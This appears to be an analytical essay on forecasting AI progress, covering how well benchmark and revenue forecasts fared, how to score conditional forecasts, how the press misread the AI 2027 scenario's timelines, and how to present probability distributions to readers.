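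Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the year-end score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. The one large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where the result was 20 percentage points above the median forecast.

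Todd also graded his own forecasts in the October 2026 review that found superforecasters too slow. He had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in August 2025 and forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. He was more bullish than most of the panel, but models reached 94% by September. He forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the same date, and models had reached 53% a year before that date. Epoch AI's respondents had forecast a higher FrontierMath score, 40%, for a target date a year earlier than his, so the choice of forecasters mattered as well as the difficulty of the question.

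Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together have annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had $100 billion by July. Even the *AI 2027* scenario, whose overall pace was too fast, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But most forecasters, including Todd, were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

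Todd blames two errors for forecasting progress that was too slow. He had set many forecasts halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and the faster trend continued. He also hadn't realized that early in a benchmark's life, a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts improved.

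In his most striking example, the median AI researcher in December 2024 expected AI to solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. But the survey asked about many milestones, and a reader who looks only at the ones AI has reached will find only misses where AI was faster than forecast, for the reason in Taggart's simulation. The benchmark and revenue questions are fairer tests because they had fixed dates, so AI could also have fallen short of the forecasts.

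### Does near-term accuracy support a long curve?

In the XPT, participants' accuracy on resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants did not lean towards either high or low risk estimates, so the tournament gives little help in choosing between them. The 38 questions covered several fields, and only a few were about AI.

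Forecasters who have repeatedly expected AI benchmark results later than they came have good reason to move the early dates in their timeline closer. Those misses are much weaker evidence about the late part, since a 90% date depends on questions such as whether progress will stall or governments will intervene. Two people can make identical forecasts for every benchmark in 2027 and disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because one thinks high scores lead quickly to real autonomy and the other doesn't.

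Better proxies would target that disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their long-run beliefs. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

The same approach works for timelines. Suppose a forecaster gives TED-AI a 40% chance by 2032. A benchmark result that would move her only to 42% or 39% is a poor proxy for that outcome. She might also think there is a 25% chance that by 2028 an AI will run a month-long research project unaided, and that she would raise her 40% to 70% if it did and lower it to 30% if it didn't. Whether this happens is a much better proxy, although it is harder to define.

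The difficulty of the questions matters too. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers five fields, including video games and mathematics. In each, it gives AI about an 80% chance of managing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. A calibrated forecaster should expect some successes and some failures on such a list, so the results can reveal both overestimates and underestimates of AI progress. Ten questions are too few to establish calibration, but the format would be easy to repeat each year.

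### When only one branch happens

Forecasts of an intervention's effect have a more basic problem, because we can observe what happens with the intervention or without it, but not both. A platform might ask for the chance of TED-AI by 2032 if governments agree on a pause, and the chance if they don't. It then voids the question whose condition isn't met.

Prediction markets handle missing outcomes with refunds. In an example from *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a trader pays $0.12 for a contract on whether a pseudonymous blogger will come out against aspartame if the blogger reveals their identity. If the blogger stays pseudonymous, the trader gets the $0.12 back. The refund is necessary because without it the price would also depend on how likely the condition was. But it also means that nobody gains or loses money by forecasting what would happen under a condition that isn't met.

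The forecast that can still be scored is also not necessarily causal. In an example from *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, the risk of nuclear attack is 1/3 given that one candidate wins an election and 1/4 given that the other does, although the winner has no effect on the risk.

Forecasters may also have a reason to lie if their forecasts determine the decision. Suppose a foundation will fund whichever of two projects has the higher forecast chance of success, and pays forecasters for improving the log score of the project it funds. The current forecasts are 70% for project A and 20% for project B. A forecaster knows that 70% is right for A, but that B's true chance is 60%. If she reports 60%, the foundation funds A and she earns nothing, since A's forecast was already correct. If she claims 75% for B, the foundation funds B, the worse project, and she can expect to gain about 0.33 points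 because 75% is much closer to 60% than 20% is.

The standard remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen and to increase the score when an unlikely option is chosen. If the foundation funds B with a probability of 1%, it multiplies the score for B by 100. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that a forecaster then has the same expected payoff as she would have in a separate, proper market for each option.

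Getting honest forecasts this way requires the decision-maker to sometimes choose an option that looks worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) also points out that when the probability of choosing an option is very small, payments become volatile and worst-case losses large. A foundation with hundreds of small grants could award a few by lottery, but a government could hardly decide whether to pause AI that way.

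### Scoring effects with randomised trials

A randomised trial applies the intervention to some people and not to others. Nobody sees both outcomes for any one person, but the difference between the group averages estimates the effect, and an analyst can compare that estimate with forecasts made before the trial.

In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope described a trial in which almost 10,000 online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes. The workers were randomly assigned to 18 conditions with different payments or psychological encouragements. The study gave 208 academic experts the average scores under three rates of pay: 1,521 points with no extra pay, 2,029 with 1 cent per 100 points, and 2,175 with 10 cents per 100 points. The experts then forecast the average scores in the other 15 conditions. One of these paid 4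 cents per 100 points, so part of their task was to fill in a point on an effect curve.

The experts' average forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and were more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Professors with more citations or a higher rank were no more accurate. The setting was unusually favourable, though, because the task was simple and the experts had three results to start from.

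DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt later helped create the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers collect forecasts of their studies before the results are known. *Forecasting Social Science* examines the platform's first 100 projects, which drew more than 53,000 forecasts, and compares forecasts with results for the 66 projects where results were available. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast still distinguished larger effects from smaller ones quite well. People who were more confident were, if anything, less accurate.

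Forecasters sometimes fail even to rank interventions correctly. In a 2021 trial led by Katherine Milkman, about 61,000 members of an American gym chain took part in 54 programmes to encourage exercise, and outside judges failed to predict which would work best. Forecasters also sometimes get the direction of an effect wrong. In METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, economists and machine learning researchers expected the tools to cut experienced programmers' working time by almost 40%, but the programmers took 19% longer with them. The result is out of date as a measure of AI tools but is still a fair test of the forecasts.

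These trials suggest that a funder should average many people's forecasts of an effect and then shrink the result. Estimates for AI policy probably need at least as much shrinking, since the forecasters never get this kind of feedback. How much more is a guess, because the trials studied keyboard tasks and gym visits, which have little in common with a treaty between rival governments.

Researchers could test parts of the case for a pause. They could randomise extra time or money across safety projects and measure how much more the projects achieve, or forecast whether companies will comply with a smaller rule and then check. But nobody can randomise the pause itself, and if governments do pause, nobody can observe what would have happened without one. Suppose two forecasters both give a 20% chance of TED-AI by 2032 if governments pause. Without a pause, one gives 70% and the other 25%, so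 the first thinks a pause would lower the chance by 50 percentage points and the second by 5. If governments do pause, both forecasters will get the same score.

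## What do readers take from a curve?

People read a timeline forecast and pass it on, usually as a single year, long before anyone can score it. The best-documented case is *AI 2027*, the April 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. The forecasters had wide distributions and said so, but nine months later they had to publish a correction to newspaper reports of their prediction.

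### How a most likely year became a missed deadline

Kokotajlo and Lifland started on the scenario early in 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work, and that the whole team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years.

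The group disclosed this, but not where most people would see it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the text to make it more engaging, subtitled his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means roughly a 1 in 5 chance of things going at least that fast. The front page's first footnote, reproduced in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, said that the scenario showed something like the authors' mode and that their medians were somewhat later. But the main text of *AI 2027* called the story "our best guess" and gave "predictive accuracy" as the goal. It also used "median" for the speed of progress within 2027, which readers could easily take to refer to the date.

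Kokotajlo's median kept moving later during 2025. FutureSearch quotes him as saying it had slipped to 2029 because of better models and slightly slower progress than he had expected. In November he wrote on X that his timelines were now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", and the group added a note about modes and medians to the scenario's front page.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took this as a retraction. He wrote that AGI was never going to arrive in Donald Trump's second term, and that a White House adviser was angry at having been misled. Kokotajlo's curve from two months later still gave TED-AI a 28% chance of arriving in that term. Marcus could still think the true chance was close to zero, but a median of 2030 doesn't support that.

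The group released its new model at the end of December, and newspapers covered it in January. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that AI would learn to code autonomously in the 2030s instead of 2027, and that superintelligence was now expected in 2034. It called this a delay of about three years, although its two dates for superintelligence are about seven years apart. TechCentral.ie made the same comparison. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), an article in the business magazine Inc, said Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. But in one of the scenario's two endings, AI becomes superintelligent in December 2027 and kills almost everyone in 2030, and in the other it does not.

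In its correction, AI Futures Project named four errors:

- Some articles implied that the authors had been confident of a milestone in 2027.
- The Washington Post compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median.
- Several papers compared the old mode with a single run of the new model at median settings, which need not give the median date.
- That run used Lifland's settings, because the website displayed them by default, but the papers presented it as Kokotajlo's view.

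The 2034 date probably came from that default run. In an interview recorded before the group's April update, Lifland told AXRP that his own median for superintelligence was about 2036, so the date the papers attributed to Kokotajlo wasn't Lifland's forecast either.

The table lists the press comparison alongside three comparisons that use the same statistic on both sides. Where the record gives only a year, the change is counted from the middle of that year.

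| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years |
| The Independent's dates for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | about 7 years |

Journalists would have had trouble building the first three rows themselves. The group admitted that the comparison was "tricky" because it hadn't shown its new mode or its old medians very prominently. It has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default and published a table with separate columns for modes, medians and runs at median settings. According to a comment under AI Futures Project's post, the authors also wrote to the contact address of every publication, and one replied, denying any error.

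Critics put more of the blame on the title. One complained that naming a year drew attention but would damage credibility once 2027 came. Lifland accepts that the title led people to focus on the exact year more than the team expected, but he thinks many readers still moved in the right direction, towards taking an early arrival seriously. Kokotajlo has said that only one of his three favourite titles, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better in hindsight.

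The critics seem right about this. The footnote shows that the authors were honest about their medians, but headlines repeat titles and almost never footnotes. A different title might have reached fewer people, though nobody knows how many fewer.

The forecasts then moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, is subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In August, AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and that a 75% pace would bring Automated Coder in mid-2027. Anyone who still remembered the forecast as "postponed" from late 2025 now had an outdated idea of what the forecasters believed.

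### Which survey result do people quote?

Researchers also report only part of each other's curves. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI produced two headline dates, 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited it, from the first two pages of Google Scholar results. Of the seven that gave either result, six gave only the one for tasks and one gave both.

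Seven papers is a small sample, but if the choice in each of the six had been random, the chance of all six using the result for tasks would have been 1 in 64. Adamczewski attributes the pattern to readers being able to pick whichever of the two results suits them. The order may also matter, since the survey paper's abstract gives the result for tasks first.

A newspaper column by Campanella (2024) reduces the survey's forecasts to one sentence, which reports a 50% chance by 2047 of an AI that beats humans at any cognitive task. The column omits the date for occupations and the 10% chance by 2027 that the survey's abstract gives for tasks. It also narrows the milestone to cognitive tasks, although the survey asked about every task.

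### Two points instead of a median

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that academics may hope people will understand a named year as a median, but most treat it as the moment when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He thinks almost everyone would hear "4 years" as "between 3 and 5". He therefore expects many people to dismiss *AI 2027*, and perhaps other people who worry about AI, if 2027 passes quietly.

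Ord offers no experiment for this, but research on weather forecasts partly supports him. In 2008 Rebecca Morss and colleagues reported a survey in which more than 1,500 Americans said what temperature they would expect if the forecast high was 75°F. Nearly all expected a range around 75 rather than exactly 75. People seem to add their own margin of error to a single number. They know from experience roughly how wide to make it for tomorrow's temperature, but they have no such experience with AGI. A margin of one year on either side is far too narrow for a curve whose 80% interval is more than twenty years wide.

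Adamczewski recommends never reducing the survey to its median year if there is any alternative. He would give the 20% and 80% points, and he drafted wording in three lengths, all based on his combined curve for tasks and occupations.

The longest version gives the median expert's probabilities for two dates and the range of disagreement among experts at each. The middle version says automation is "unlikely (20%)" to be feasible by 2048 but probably (80%) will be by 2103. The shortest says only that it is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103".

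The middle version is the best of the three for most purposes. Its two dates make it hard to mistake the forecast for a deadline, and its percentages make the uncertainty explicit. The shortest version leaves out the 40% chance that the date falls outside the range, so a reader could take 2048 for the earliest possible date. This advice doesn't depend on Adamczewski's way of combining the answers and works just as well for the original curve for tasks.

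Reporting two points on the forecast curve would have made coverage of *AI 2027* much less dramatic. In April 2025, Alexander put 2027 near the team's 20% point, and early in 2026 Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's own figure must have been higher in April 2025, since his median was then 2028. Even so, a remaining chance of about 20% would have made it hard to write a headline saying the predicted catastrophe was off.

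### What experiments on charts have found

A forecaster with more space can show the whole curve, but readers can misread charts too. Researchers have mostly tested how people read charts about weather, buses and medical results, so their findings apply to AI timelines only by analogy.

The closest analogy is waiting for a bus, whose arrival time is also uncertain. In 2018 Michael Fernandes and colleagues paid people according to how well they decided when to leave for a bus stop. Some saw only a single predicted time, while others saw a sentence about the uncertainty, a cumulative curve or a quantile dot plot. A quantile dot plot shows a distribution as a pile of equally likely dots, much like the chips in the roulette method. With 50 dots, each representing a 2% chance, people earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, 5 percentage points more than those who saw only a single time,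 and their decisions were more consistent. People who saw cumulative curves did almost as well. Those who saw sentences did worse, and the effect of a sentence depended on which probability it mentioned.

Dots help because people can count them. A passenger can find the chance that the bus comes within ten minutes by counting the dots up to that point instead of judging an area. But the advantage over a smooth density is modest. In a 2016 experiment by Matthew Kay and colleagues, people's probability estimates varied about 1.15 times as much with density plots as with dot plots.

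A cumulative curve works less well when readers want a central value. In 1987 Harald Ibrekk and Granger Morgan tested nine displays on well-educated people with little technical training. Some of them badly misjudged the mean when shown only a cumulative curve, while people shown a density tended to choose its peak as the mean. On a lopsided curve like Kokotajlo's, the peak comes well before the median. Ibrekk and Morgan recommended printing the density and the cumulative curve one above the other, on the same horizontal scale, with the mean marked. For a timeline that allows for "never", the mark has to be the median. However, in 2020 Alex Kale, Kay and Jessica Hullman found that adding the mean to several kinds of chart made people discount the uncertainty slightly.

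Shaded ranges cause a more basic confusion, because people may not realise that the shading stands for uncertainty. In a 2013 study, Sonia Savelli and Susan Joslyn showed people an 80% interval for a temperature. About a third of those who saw it as a graphic thought its ends were the daytime high and the night-time low. People who read the same interval as text hardly ever made this mistake. A reader might similarly think a bar from 2027 to 2050 shows the period over which AGI will gradually arrive.

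A fan chart shows a quantity over time, with bands that widen into the future. It suits a forecast of AI companies' revenue better than a forecast of a single arrival date. American hurricane maps use a similar shape, a cone that should contain the centre of the storm about two-thirds of the time. In experiments by Lace Padilla and colleagues, published in 2017, people tended to read the widening cone as a growing storm. Drawing many possible tracks instead reduced that error, but people then gave too much weight to any single track that crossed the place they cared about. The early plots of the AI researcher survey showed the curves of a few dozen randomly chosen respondents and may have had the same problem.

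Readers also pay too little attention to how much a band contains. In three studies of COVID-19 forecasts with 1,299 participants, Padilla and colleagues found that trust stayed high even when intervals were labelled 50% or 25%. Adamczewski's plot shades only the middle half of experts' curves, so a reader who takes that band for the full range of opinion will overlook half of the experts.

The band in the original survey plots is worse because it shows only the sampling error of the average. In 2020 Jake Hofman, Daniel Goldstein and Hullman compared such error bars with bars showing how much individual outcomes vary. People who saw the narrower bars overestimated the effect of a treatment and were willing to pay more for it.

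An animated chart can show uncertainty without bands. It displays one possible outcome for a fraction of a second, then another, and the viewer notices how often each kind appears. In 2015, Hullman, Paul Resnick and Eytan Adar compared these animations with error bars and violin plots, which show a distribution's shape as a symmetrical outline. People judged how often one quantity would exceed another much more accurately from the animations, but they were about equally accurate with all three displays when judging a single quantity.

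For timelines, animation would therefore be most useful with two milestones. Lifland told AXRP that his medians for Automated Coder and TED-AI were three years apart, but that his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. A reader shown two separate curves will naturally subtract one median from the other and get the wrong answer. If each frame of an animation showed both dates from the same simulated future, the reader could see the typical gap over many frames.

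### Words against numbers

A commenter on AI Futures Project's correction suggested a fixed vocabulary for probabilities, like the one the CIA analyst Sherman Kent proposed in 1964. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has long used such a scale, in which "very likely" means a probability above 90%. In 2009 David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por found that readers took these phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended, and that their interpretations varied with their views on climate change. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase worked better, and a later study found the same in 24 countries. Adamczewski's "unlikely (20%)" also puts a number beside the phrase.

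Forecasters sometimes worry that giving wide ranges will make them look ignorant. In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that admitting uncertainty about a fact lowered trust only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked people to decide whether to treat roads against ice. Those who got probabilities made better decisions than those who didn't, and kept more of their trust when forecasts went wrong. But each forecast covered a single night, so people could see repeatedly how the probabilities worked out, which they can't do with an AGI forecast.

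### What to publish at each length

A forecaster who has room for only one sentence can name the milestone, the main condition and two points on the curve. Halstead's August 2026 figures for Automated Coder could be reported as "If nobody slows AI down, a leading company is unlikely (10%) to have an AI that can replace its software engineers by January 2027, but will probably (80%) have one by January 2035." This sentence leaves out the median, which is the number readers are most likely to treat as a deadline.

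A small table can include the median without letting it stand alone. The same forecast then looks like this:

| Chance that Automated Coder has arrived | By |
|---|---|
| 10% | January 2027 |
| 50% | January 2029 |
| 60% | January 2030 |
| 80% | January 2035 |
| 90% | January 2050 |

The last 10% covers later dates and "never". A forecaster who has a separate figure for "never" should add it as a row. When she updates the forecast, she should print the old quantiles beside the new ones and keep the mode in its own labelled column. If *AI 2027* had done this in December 2025, journalists would have had a correct comparison to copy.

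A cumulative curve is a good default plot because readers can read off the chance by any date. A dot plot is probably better for a general audience. If the plot shows a group's forecast, the label on the band should describe in words what the band contains, such as "half of the experts' curves lie in this area". Sampling error can go in a footnote.

A data file lets others ask questions the forecaster didn't think of. Adamczewski published the survey data with the code that turns it into curves, so anyone can change the pooling method or separate the two questions again. Earlier analyses had relied on notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. His flexible curves come from a paid service with proprietary methods, but he stored its results so others can reproduce the plots.

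For a simulation, the most useful file lists the dates of all the milestones in each run, because readers can't recover the gaps between milestones from separate curves. The file should also state which settings produce the author's forecast, since four newspapers took whatever the website displayed first to be that forecast.
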